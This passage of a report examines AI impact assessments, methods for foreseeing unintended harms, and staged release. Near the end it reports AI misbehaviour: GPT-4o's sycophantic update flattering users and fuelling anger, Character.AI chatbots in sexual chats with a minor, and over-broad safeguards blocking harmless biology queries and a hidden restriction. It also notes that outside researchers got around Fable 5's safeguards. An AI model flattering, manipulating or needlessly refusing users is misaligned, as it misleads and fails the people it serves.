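A department completes the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. Many questions have two versions. At design, the department says whether it *will* test the system on people with a variety of disabilities, and before production it says whether it *has*. Because the second answer reports what the department has done rather than what it promises to do, somebody could check it. The department publishes the second assessment as the final result, so the public may not see what changed between the two.

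Afterwards, the department has to review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, operate in a fast-changing environment or reach Level III or IV. Its reason is that risks are hard to anticipate fully while a system is still in development.

### A worked score

Suppose a department builds a system that helps officials decide which disability benefit applications to examine first. The department's answers to the risk questions add up to 90 of a possible 169 points, or 53.3%, which puts the system at Level III.

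If the department has 61 of the 77 mitigation points, or 79.2%, it gets no deduction and the system stays at Level III. With one more point, from any mitigation question, it has 80.5%, and the current score falls by 13.5 to 76.5. That is 45.3% of the maximum, so the system drops to Level II. (If "15%" meant 15 percentage points rather than 15% of the raw score, the result would be 38.3%, also Level II.)

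Reducing a score by 15% matters most for the riskiest systems. It moves a Level II system down a level only if its raw score is below about 29%, and a Level III system only if its raw score is below about 59%, both near the bottom of their bands. At Level IV, it works for raw scores up to about 88%, which covers the lower half of the band.

A department can also earn the deduction without consulting anyone. Consultation accounts for only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and the other 67 make up 87% of the total, well above the threshold. This is a weakness if the aim is to find unintended effects, because the people who live with a system are often the ones who can predict how it will go wrong.

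The Secretariat says that carrying out the required mitigations does not change a project's level, and that only a new assessment can. But every project gets a new assessment before production, so a department could in principle adopt safeguards because its system was at Level III, report them in the second assessment, and end up at Level II with fewer requirements. One can defend this as a reward for good work, but the defense is weaker because most of the mitigation questions cover only whether a process exists, not how well the safeguards work.

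An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* page described a shorter questionnaire, with 51 risk questions worth 126 points and 34 mitigation questions worth 46. The 80% threshold and 15% deduction were the same.

### What the Canadian questions pick up

Some of the questions can help departments find unintended effects. The full wording is in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025). A department must say which groups will suffer the most significant negative impacts, what happens to people whom the system wrongly includes or overlooks, and whether people could lose out because the system is not applied to them. It also rates possible effects on rights, equality, health, economic interests and ecosystems, and says how long a decision's effects could last and whether they are reversible.

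No question directly covers whether the system predicts the quantity the department cares about, so an assessment could have missed the flaw in the hospital software that predicted cost instead of need. One question is whether variables in the system could be proxies for protected characteristics such as race, but the software's flaw was in its target, not its inputs. Another is about performance across different groups, but the software predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. A third is about biases in the training data that could lead to discrimination. A team could have raised the problem there if it knew about unequal spending on care, but otherwise it might have answered "no" in good faith.

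The questionnaire also has little on whether the system should be deployed at all. It asks whether the department considered non-automated alternatives. But when it asks what would happen without the system, the listed answers are that the department could not deliver the service, or that the service would be slow, costly, of lower quality or short of its targets. A department that expects to manage well without the system has to choose "other". A draft in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2024) came closest to asking whether the system was worth having, with a question on whether its effectiveness in meeting clients' needs exceeded its potential impacts. The 2025 text dropped this question.

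Suppose applicants for the disability benefit discover that the phrase "unable to leave the house" moves them up the queue. People with a good adviser use it, and others with the same condition wait longer. The department might foresee this if it consulted advice charities, and it could describe the effect in a text box. But points come from the listed answers, so the description would affect the score only if it led the department to choose a different answer.

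If nobody foresees the effect, the questionnaire could still help catch it indirectly, through questions about whether the department tests its datasets for "unexpected outcomes", collects feedback from the system's users and monitors changes in performance. But the users may be officials who never see the applicants left waiting, and performance may look fine if the department measures only how quickly it clears the queue.

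### When nobody knows the answer

The Secretariat instructs departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it is not sure it has. But the lowest score on a risk question means the least risk, so the tool scores unknown risks as low.

Suppose that two risk questions, worth three points each, account for 6 of the benefit system's 90 points. If the department investigates and finds that both risks are real, the system scores 53.3% and is at Level III. If the department does not investigate and follows the instruction, the system scores 84 points, or 49.7%, and is at Level II. Not knowing the two answers lowers the system by one level, the same reduction that 62 points of mitigation produced.

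The rule makes sense early in the design phase, when a team may not know much about the data or the final model. If every unknown answer counted as the highest risk, many modest projects would start at Level III or IV. The second assessment lets the department replace its guesses, but some unknowns will remain, and a department that would prefer a lower level has little reason to resolve them. The tool could instead give unknown answers the lowest score at design and the highest before production, which would allow for early ignorance and still give the department a reason to find out.

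A few questions handle doubt better because they let a department answer "unsure" and require it to explain why. These questions cover whether the department's data represent the people it serves, whether the training data contain harmful biases, and whether the department will consult the people the system affects most. A reviewer can follow up on the explanation, however the answer affects the score.

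None of this helps with effects that nobody has thought of. A team answers "unknown" only when it recognises a gap in its knowledge, and officials who rate the effect on health as "moderate" are weighing only the effects that occurred to them. A stricter rule for unknown answers would make departments more careful about doubts they already have. To find effects they haven't foreseen, they need to talk to more people before filling in the form and watch the system more closely afterwards.

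### What other instruments ask

UNESCO's instrument covers unexpected effects more fully. For each group of principles, such as fairness or privacy, it has a table of possible harms where the team sorts the affected parties into "primary", "secondary" and "unexpected/unintended". UNESCO admits that parties in the last category are hard to identify and suggests using it to brainstorm about extreme or unlikely scenarios. The team cannot list truly unforeseen parties in advance, but once it has written a scenario down, it can plan for it.

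UNESCO's instrument also covers how likely each harm is, whereas Canada's tool mainly covers how large an impact could be. UNESCO lists the interests and incentives of the system's users among the things to consider, which might lead a team to ask what an applicant would gain by learning the right phrase. Canada's tool also includes a question about incentives, but it concerns malicious actors, so it doesn't cover an applicant who repeats an adviser's wording.

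UNESCO also requires the team to say which extreme cases would justify stopping the system immediately. A stopping rule can catch unforeseen effects if it refers to outcomes instead of causes. The clinic could decide to switch off its software if any caller with an emergency fails to reach a person within two minutes. The rule would work whether the cause was a strong accent, a software update or something nobody had imagined.

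The Council of Europe's HUDERIA, a voluntary method that its committee on AI adopted in 2024, covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Canada's assessment includes questions about rights but doesn't rate damage to democratic institutions. That omission may matter more for a system that ranks political news than for one that sorts benefit claims. Under HUDERIA, the team starts with the setting in which the system will operate and has a separate process for involving the people it may affect. The team then rates the risks and plans mitigations. Because engagement is a separate process, the team would find it harder to skip the conversations that reveal unforeseen effects.

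ISO/IEC 42005:2025, an international standard that offers guidance to organisations of any kind, recommends documenting unintended uses and reasonably foreseeable misuse alongside the intended uses. Canada touches on the same problem when it asks how a department will confine a system to the needs it is meant to address, but the standard calls for the team to list the other uses, as far as it can imagine them. A benefits department might then realise that managers could use the queue to judge how fast each official works.

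These instruments have weaknesses that Canada's does not. UNESCO's ratings do not add up to a score that triggers peer review, and UNESCO only encourages governments to publish the results. A busy team could leave the "unexpected" category blank without consequence. Canada's questionnaire is cruder, but a department takes on duties based on its answers, and the public can read them. A Canadian department could fill in UNESCO's tables first and use the findings to answer Canada's questions.

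## How can people foresee effects that nobody intends?

Somebody has to think of the possible effects to list in an impact assessment, and people without help tend to think of the same few. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked participants what harms a consumer health system might cause. Among participants who had no help, 79% of answers fell into three of 17 categories: worse health or well-being, loss of a service or benefit, and breaches of privacy. These are sensible answers, but a team that stops there will miss effects that depend on how people adapt to a system, such as the clinic's callers learning to say "getting worse".

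Methods for foreseeing unintended effects differ mainly in where the ideas come from. A team can question itself more systematically, ask the people who will live with the system, look up what went wrong elsewhere, or have a language model write examples.

### Structured brainstorming

Open discussion is a poor way to collect ideas from a group, because people have to wait their turn and worry about how the others will judge them. Structured methods give everyone a specific question instead. In a pre-mortem, a technique popularised by the psychologist Gary Klein, the team imagines that the project has already failed, and each member writes down why. People can voice doubts more easily this way because they have been asked to be pessimistic.

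To make a Futures Wheel, a team assumes that the system has become commonplace and writes this in the middle of a board. The team asks what happens next and writes the answers in a ring around it. It then asks the same question about each answer, for three rings in all. For an Empathy Map, the team picks one person whom the system affects and fills in what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels.

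*When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) tested the wheel and the map in ten workshops with 54 people from universities and companies. The teams listed benefits, risks and mitigations for either a companion chatbot or a system that allocates donor kidneys. Half of the teams also had an AI assistant that gave hints on request, sorted ideas into groups and looked up past incidents. Five raters from a pool of people who worked in law or AI engineering then scored each idea.

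For the chatbot, teams with the assistant listed 96 risks and teams without it listed 80. Raters found the assisted teams' risks more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5) but no more novel. For the kidney system, teams with the assistant listed 46 risks and the others 42, and most of the ratings barely differed. The risks people came up with themselves tended to be more systemic and longer-term, while the assistant mostly produced risks about what the model could or could not do. This is a drawback when looking for unintended effects, because many of them arise when the model works as designed.

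Govers and colleagues also report that the structured methods clearly beat free discussion, which they tried only for the chatbot. But the ten workshops covered two systems, up to three methods, and teams with and without the assistant, so each combination was tested in only one workshop. One unusually good group could therefore account for a difference.

The Futures Wheel also requires everyone on the team to agree that an effect is plausible before adding it to the first ring. This rule suits forecasting better than searching for surprises, because a receptionist who expects callers to learn the right phrase may be the only person in the room who believes they will. A team would do better to write the idea down and note who disagreed.

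### Asking the people affected

To consult people such as the clinic's receptionists, a team needs a plain description of the system and some access to the place where it will operate. The team asks them how they do things now and what they would do differently with the system in place. This gives the team a list of possible harms, along with facts about the setting that it didn't know.

Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, argue that experts can narrow the range of harms an assessment considers, and that lay people may notice everyday consequences that experts overlook. They distinguish active stakeholders, who build or run a system, from passive ones, who are affected by it without taking part. A team will hear from active stakeholders in its regular meetings but may have to seek out passive ones.

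The kidney workshops give some indirect support for this. Govers and colleagues did not select participants for experience with transplants, and the kidney teams ran out of ideas sooner than the chatbot teams. The AI assistant did little to help. A dialysis patient or a transplant nurse might have helped more, though nobody tested that.

Consultation can also miss effects. The people who turn up are often those with time and confidence, and one patient cannot speak for all patients. People also find it hard to react to a system they have never seen, and may repeat what they have read when asked what worries them about AI. It probably works better to ask them to describe the last time they tried to get an appointment, and to work out from the answer where the system would change things.

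### Looking up past failures

Several tools search records of past incidents for ones that might recur. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes two predecessors. BLIP extracts undesirable consequences of digital technologies from online articles, summarises them and sorts them into categories. While a developer writes a prompt for an AI application, Farsight retrieves incident reports whose text resembles the prompt. It also suggests uses, affected people and harms, which the developer can edit.

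Resemblance between texts is a crude guide, because two products can fail in the same way without sharing much vocabulary. RiskLens therefore also compares features. Its first version used eight, including the type of technology, the field of application, the users and the scale of operation. The tool scores each past incident against a new product as follows:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β_text·s + b)

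Each m is 1 if the product and the incident match on that feature and 0 otherwise, while s measures how similar their descriptions are. Training sets the β weights and the constant b, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. The developer sees the five highest-scoring incidents, each with a generated scenario of how something similar could happen with the new product, risk ratings, and suggested mitigations.

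For a digital wallet that stores receipts, RiskLens selected an incident in which users of the chatbot service Character AI could see other people's private conversations and account details. Text matching alone selected a dispute over the images used to train Adobe's image generator. The Character AI incident is the more useful warning, even though a wallet and a companion chatbot have little in common on the surface.

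Tang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o judge 246 such pairs, and it chose the RiskLens option in 86% of them. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train RiskLens, so the result partly shows that the tool learned to match GPT-4o's judgments. One of the researchers rated a sample of 50 pairs and agreed with GPT-4o on 43, which is reassuring but not an independent check.

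In the user study, 21 people with AI experience drew up a plan for assessing a product's risks, used the tool and then revised the plan. They rated the revised plans higher on all 11 scales, including completeness and confidence. The study had no control group, and only the participants rated the plans. People who have just spent time improving a plan are likely to think it is better.

The participants' complaints may be the more valuable result, because they showed what the designers of a tool for foreseeing harm had missed. Participants wanted to know which vulnerable groups an incident had hurt, which country's law applied and what safeguards were already in place. None of this was among the eight features the researchers had chosen, and Tang and colleagues added 13 more in response.

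### Crossing behaviours with people

A search of past incidents cannot find a harm that has never happened. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model to write examples of possible harms. The user describes a planned deployment, and the tool pairs common ways AI systems misbehave with people the system could affect, then describes a possible harm for each pair.

ECHO replaces general misbehaviour with five biases that enter at different stages of a project:

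- **Representation bias:** the data leave out part of the population.
- **Measurement bias:** a convenient stand-in poorly captures the thing that matters.
- **Algorithmic bias:** design choices produce more errors for some groups than for others.
- **Evaluation bias:** the tests do not reflect the people who will use the system.
- **Deployment bias:** people use the system in a setting or role it was not designed for.

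Tantalaki and colleagues turn each bias into a short scenario about a particular field and a particular kind of person. They then collect predictions of the resulting harms from human participants and a language model, and put them in a table organized by bias and stakeholder. In trials on disease diagnosis and hiring, the predicted harms varied with the setting. The predictions are opinions about what is plausible, so the table is a list of harms to investigate. It is useful because it links each harm to a decision that somebody can change. For example, the hospital software that predicted cost instead of need is a classic case of measurement bias, and a team working through that column would have had to ask whether spending was a fair measure of illness.

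### One chatbot, two methods

Suppose a benefits agency plans a chatbot that asks applicants about their circumstances, explains the rules and drafts the application form. The team first fills in a grid of behaviours and people. A small part of it might look like this:

| | Gets a rule wrong | Works worse in some languages | People use it for something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Applicant** | Never claims money she is entitled to | Takes an hour over a form that others finish in ten minutes | Follows its advice on an appeal and misses the deadline |
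| **Caseworker** | Rejects forms that would have been valid | Has to phone applicants to untangle their answers | Reads the chatbot's summary instead of the form |
| **Advice charity** | Spends its time on avoidable appeals | Becomes the translation service | Gets blamed for advice it never gave |

The grid is useful for foreseeing unintended effects. Each entry lists who could be harmed and what would cause the harm, and the team could turn most entries into a test to run before launch, such as timing applicants in several languages.

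Next, the team draws a Futures Wheel with "most applicants use the chatbot" in the middle. In the first ring, forms arrive complete and more people apply. In the second, the extra applications create a backlog, and the agency closes its phone line because few people call. Thousands of forms also describe disability in nearly the same words because the chatbot drafted them. In the third ring, the repeated wording leads officials to suspect fraud and ask for more medical evidence, so honest applicants wait longer.

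The grid would not have led the team to that last effect, because the effect involves no misbehaviour. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (Smith, Deng and colleagues, 2025) suggests that practitioners ask whether a model could harm people "regardless of if it fails or succeeds", and the wheel is a way to examine the harm a model could do when it succeeds. But the wheel represents applicants only as a group. It left out the applicant who struggles in her second language and the caseworker who stops reading the forms.

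Both methods missed the applicant who shares a phone with a controlling partner. The partner can open the saved conversation and see that she is asking about benefits for people who live alone. A worker at a women's refuge would probably raise this risk within minutes. The team could have found it with a grid, but only if someone had thought to include the right row.

### Stories, and people who think the exercise doesn't apply to them

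A story describes one person in one situation and leaves readers to imagine what else could go wrong. Zhao and colleagues used language models to simulate scenes between patients, clinicians and an AI system, and then to condense each scene into five sentences. Forty-five participants filled in a form about an AI system's intended use, benefits and harms. One group had only the form, another read stories first, and a third discussed the stories with simulated experts.

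The researchers measured the variety of harms with Shannon entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of a group's answers that fall into category i. H is 0 if all the answers fall into one category and about 4.09 if they are spread evenly over all 17. The form-only group scored 2.33, equivalent to an even spread over about 5 categories. The readers scored 2.93 (about 8 categories) and the discussion group 3.70 (about 13). Cultural and political harms came up only in the discussion group.

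Some of that variety may have come directly from the stories and the simulated experts. The two people who sorted the answers into categories agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and most participants had technical backgrounds. More variety also doesn't help if the additional harms are far-fetched.

All these methods work only if people are willing to use them. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, observed a technology organisation whose governance team provided templates, training and personal coaching in responsible AI (RAI). Data scientists mostly ignored this support. One team filled in the templates afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When asked about a project's risks, one data scientist immediately replied that there were none. The researchers suspect that news coverage had taught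 people to equate harm with race and gender bias, so anyone whose product seemed to involve neither felt excused from looking for harms.

One proposed way to foresee unintended harm is the "sticky story", a concrete and surprising account of severe harm that a practitioner's own product could cause. In one example, maintenance software learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift and keeps postponing repairs to it, until the one employee who depends on the lift is trapped for hours.

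Nahar and colleagues tested such stories on 29 practitioners, who looked for harms in their own projects. Everyone did one task without stories, then a second with either ordinary AI-written stories or sticky ones. With ordinary stories, the average time spent rose from 7.5 to 8.3 minutes, and participants added an average of 0.31 new categories of harm. With sticky stories, the time rose from 5.4 to 16.6 minutes, and they added 1.38. One man had said that societal harm had nothing to do with code generation, but after reading a sticky story he conceded that his tool might favour English.

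The story task always came second, so practice could explain part of the change within each group, but it does not readily explain the gap between the groups. The few participants who already cared about responsible AI did about equally well with either kind of story. Two months later, the researchers wrote to 25 participants, and nine replied. The six respondents who had read sticky stories described changes such as stricter data checks, but people who had made no changes may have been less likely to reply.

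### From a long list to a decision

The more possible harms a method finds, the more someone has to read. For example, a grid of ten behaviours and 20 groups of people has 200 cells, each of which could hold several harms. In the user study for *Farsight* (2024), 42 participants listed 895 distinct harms for a handful of simple AI features, such as an email summariser.

Ranking the harms is of limited help because people rank them differently. Three raters scored each Farsight harm for likelihood and severity on a four-point scale. They gave likelihood scores of 3, 1 and 2 to the possibility that an email tool would leak other users' data. Nahar and colleagues avoided the problem by showing only the two most severe stories at first. This is a good way to get attention, but it leaves out common, minor harms such as an hour wasted on a form.

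Shortening impact assessment reports seems to help the people who have to decide. Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Assessment Card*, condensed reports into cards and tested them on 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each participant read a card about one supermarket system and a full report about another, and after each wrote an email recommending or opposing the system. Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which document the writer had used. Emails based on the card averaged 3.33 out of 5, compared with 2.12 for those based on the report, and people finished faster with the card.

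The difference is large, but it reflects how well people argue from harms that somebody else has already found. Some participants thought the card was too simple for a complex decision. The writer of such a card also has to leave things out, and a strange effect that only one person believes in is an obvious thing to omit.

Other studies have looked mainly at whether people can use a tool and like it. Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values and Harms*, surveyed 30 designers and interviewed 12 about a set of cards that pair values with harms. The designers found the cards clear and valuable. Deng, Barocas and Wortman Vaughan (2025) developed an impact assessment template for computing researchers in industry and tried it with 15 research interns. Trials of this size can reveal a confusing question,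 but they provide little evidence about which harms users would still miss, and people can like a tool that doesn't help them find any harms.

### Do the predictions come true?

Language models learn from what people have already written, so when asked to foresee harms, they may readily list the ones that journalists have covered. One way to check is to sort the harms they generate into categories and see which are most common. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) does this for several models, drawing on a large and varied collection of harms from news reports. News can also broaden an assessment, since it covers social and cultural effects that a panel of experts might overlook. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* argues for training models on news for this reason. It judges the generated harms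 by their coherence, structure, relevance and plausibility, though a widely known harm can score well on all four.

People can get a model to write less familiar stories. Nahar and colleagues gave the model its own first drafts as examples of what to avoid. By an automated rating, 78% of the resulting stories were surprising, compared with 35% of ordinary ones. The share that were relevant fell from 98% to 89%, which seems an acceptable trade-off.

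None of these user studies checked whether the predicted harms later occurred. The researchers counted harms, measured their variety, or had people rate them, often for systems that did not exist. Tang and colleagues came closest by testing RiskLens on 150 products newer than its training data, but they again asked GPT-4o which past incident was more relevant instead of checking whether the products had hurt anyone. A team choosing between a grid and a wheel therefore has evidence about which will give it more to discuss, but almost none about which leads to predictions that are more often right.

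Researchers could run a better test with the RiskLens collection, which includes 9,688 products gathered up to October 2024 and 1,688 incidents added between then and June 2026. They could apply each method to the older products, without showing it anything from the later period, and count how many of its predictions match later incidents and how many incidents it failed to predict. The count would be imperfect because incident databases contain only what somebody noticed and reported, which rarely includes minor problems such as a slightly unfair queue. Also, if a team heeded a correct warning and fixed the problem, the warning would look like a false alarm, much like Merton's self-defeating prediction.

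## How can release be limited, and how are unforeseen effects caught?

A developer that decides to release a system has a list of predicted harms but little idea of how complete the list is. It can limit who uses the system and what the system will do for them, so that an unpredicted harm reaches fewer people. It can also watch for such harms after release, but this helps only if it can still change or withdraw the system.

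The main options run roughly from the narrowest release to the widest, and developers often combine them:

| Release option | What it protects against | What it costs | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Faults reaching customers before staff have met them | Staff are unlike most users | Yes, quickly |
| Pilot | A common fault reaching everybody at once | Delay, and rare harms may not show up | Yes, while the old way of working still exists |
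| Invited users | Misuse by strangers | The developer picks who benefits first | Yes, by ending access |
| Vetted professions | Misuse of abilities that some professionals need | Paperwork, and exclusion of people who can't prove their work | Yes, but users keep what they have learned or made |
| Age or country limits | Harm to a group at particular risk, or a breach of the law | Identity checks, and mistakes about who people are | Yes, in either direction |
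| Restricted functions | Dangerous uses, whoever attempts them | Refusals of harmless requests | Yes, in either direction |
| General availability | The benefits going only to a chosen few | Even a rare harm reaches many people | Partly, because people come to depend on the system |
| Open weights | Dependence on one company, and faults that only outsiders would look for | Users can remove the safeguards | No |

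### Starting small

According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where this helped. During limited internal use, a model built for long tasks failed in ways that the company's pre-release tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and later restored limited access. But unlike most members of the public, a company's staff know roughly what the system is and how to stop it.

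A pilot tests the system with ordinary users, but a small one will probably miss rare harms. If a system seriously harms one user in 10,000, the chance that a pilot with n users includes at least one case is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ. This is about 10% for 1,000 users and reaches 95% at about 30,000. A pilot can therefore reveal more common problems, such as a phone system mishearing people with blocked noses, but a month without a disaster is weak evidence that disasters won't happen.

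Inviting particular users lets a developer choose people who will look for problems. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released four versions over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) to 1.5 billion. Meanwhile, four research institutions studied the model under special agreements. Cornell University, for example, tested how readily people believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists could use it.

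OpenAI's staff also watched online forums. They found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. They thought press coverage of the original announcement had prompted the discussion, so the warning may have attracted some interest in misuse.

The delay in releasing GPT-2 could not last, because other people were learning to build similar models. A student at the Technical University of Munich replicated GPT-2 and decided not to publish it, but a group at Brown University published a similar model. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that withholding the model would not stop a determined group from reproducing it, and that they could not easily observe governments or sophisticated criminals. The lack of visible misuse might mean that the caution worked, that it was unnecessary, or that the misuse happened out of sight.

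Invited testers depend on the developer's goodwill. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that they might worry about losing early access if they publish unflattering results, and suggests that a neutral "staged release board" could choose the testers instead. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) goes further and proposes that regulators, not developers, should run the tiers of access.

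In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) arranged the ways developers release AI systems on a scale with six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. More open releases let outsiders study a system more thoroughly but give the developer less control over it. Solaiman treated who gets access as a separate choice, since a developer can offer a hosted model to everyone or to a few. That choice has since become more important for the most capable models.

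### One model, two products

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) presents two products with the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is available to all users and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes.

Anthropic split the model because the same request can be useful or dangerous depending on who sends it. A security engineer and a thief may look for the same flaw in a program, the engineer to repair it and the thief to exploit it. Restricting functions stops both, but vetting lets the engineer through if their organisation can prove what it does.

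The company reached this arrangement in steps. In April 2026 it gave an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software. TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026) puts the number at about 150 organisations. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted.

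Fable's safeguards rely heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers it and the user gets a notice. The developer must set a threshold for how suspicious a request has to look before the classifier flags it. A lower threshold catches more of the dangerous requests but also flags more harmless ones. At the June launch, Anthropic deliberately set a low threshold and reported that the classifiers affected fewer than 5% of sessions.

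That average combines users who were affected very differently. Someone writing a novel might never have noticed the safeguards, but Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) acknowledges that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. People who asked what their laboratory results meant could get an answer from the weaker model instead. Anthropic argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August it introduced a classifier that cut these interruptions by about 85% in its tests, though questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model.

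Starting with broad limits and narrowing them later makes sense when the possible harm is catastrophic, because a developer can lift an unnecessary restriction but cannot undo an epidemic. Anthropic can count the harmless questions it blocked, but the benefit of the limits is hard to measure because nobody knows how many attacks would otherwise have happened.

Outside the restricted fields, the safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% with its safeguards on in a benchmark of scientific research tasks, compared with 75.3% for Mythos.

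Users also need to know that a limit exists. Anthropic originally restricted Fable 5's help with building advanced language models without telling the people affected. Fortune (2026) reported that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that it later made the restriction visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Even a rarely applied limit makes unintended effects harder to find if it is hidden. A researcher who gets a poor answer may blame the model or their own question, and never report that a safeguard was wrongly applied.

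### Limits by age and country

Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters, tightened its age limits after harm had occurred. A 14-year-old user, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide after forming sexual relationships with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. In October 2024, on the day his family sued, the company introduced measures to block sexual conversations with minors.

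A year later, after several more lawsuits, Fortune (2025) reported that the company would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November 2025. Until then, it limited these chats to two hours a day at first and then to less. This removed the format in which young people could form a bond with a character, whereas the earlier restriction had covered one kind of content. If a team had asked before launch what would happen if the product succeeded and teenagers became deeply attached to it, they might have considered the wider restriction then.

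An age limit only works if the company can tell how old its users are. Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s* describes age checks that combine the company's own model with outside tools such as Persona. Such checks can mistake a 17-year-old for an adult or an adult for a child, and users may have to hand over more personal information to correct a mistake. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about the checks and about wider harms from chatbots, although child safety advocates praised the age limit. Other risks remain even without open-ended chat, and Australia's eSafety Commissioner warns that young people could come across unsuitable material because anyone can create a character.

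Nationality can be even harder to check. On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of the safeguards. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

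The order was aimed at only some users, but the company cut off all of them because it could not tell them apart. Developers could avoid this by working out before release which groups they might have to exclude and whether they could recognise them. The episode also shows how quickly a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, and how disruptive this is once customers have built the model into their work.

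### Publishing the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. Solaiman notes that downloadable models make thorough outside research easier, but that developers struggle to track their use and users can more easily disable safety filters. Publishing weights also spreads power beyond a few large companies, although many people lack the hardware to run the largest models.

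*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with hosted access, which lets a developer update or withdraw every copy with little disruption. The developer would publish the weights later if it was confident that they posed minimal systemic risk. This plan requires good security in the meantime, because a leak could cut short months of planned testing. Stability AI started with hosted access to its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

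### Releasing early in order to learn

OpenAI uses the term "iterative deployment" for releasing systems in steps and learning from how people use them. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that this approach improves understanding of safety and misuse through real use, gives society time to adapt, and lets people benefit from the systems. This argument relies on the assumption that AI develops continuously, so that experience with the current system helps with the next one. If a new system's abilities were suddenly very different from those of its predecessors, experience with earlier systems would offer less protection.

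OpenAI began selling access to its language models in 2020 and reported that misuse in the first two years often took different forms from those it had feared most. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) makes a similar point about medicines, whose side effects and off-label uses are nearly impossible to anticipate before release, especially in groups under-represented in trials. But it also argues that monitoring after release should supplement testing before release, not replace it.

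Elon Musk's company xAI takes a similar view to OpenAI's. xAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), describes public use of its chatbot Grok on the social network X as an "accelerant" for identifying and mitigating risks. The evaluators found no evidence that xAI had asked the public what level of risk was acceptable.

A serious objection to iterative deployment is that users bear the risks of the experiment. Volunteers in a drug trial know they are in one. They sign a consent form and can leave, and an independent committee can stop the trial. Someone who opens a chatbot after an update usually has none of these protections. People who never chose the system, such as walk-in patients at a clinic that uses it, can't leave the experiment either.

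Defenders of staged release can reply that testing never removes every surprise, so somebody always has to be the first to use a system, and releasing it in stages keeps that group small. This is a good argument for releasing in small steps, but a weaker one for releasing early. The objection is much weaker if the first users volunteer, know what is new and can easily switch back. GPT-2's research partners had agreed to study a model that might be dangerous, which put them in a very different position from ordinary ChatGPT users.

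OpenAI now cites its treatment of GPT-2 as an example of too much caution for a system's apparent power, and contrasts it with iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, who worked on the release, considers it fully consistent with that approach. The 2019 account supports Brundage, since OpenAI released the model in four steps and used what it learned from the smaller versions to decide about releasing the larger ones.

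### The update that flattered people

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the new version within days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to make the model's personality feel more intuitive and effective across various tasks. Instead, the model became sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

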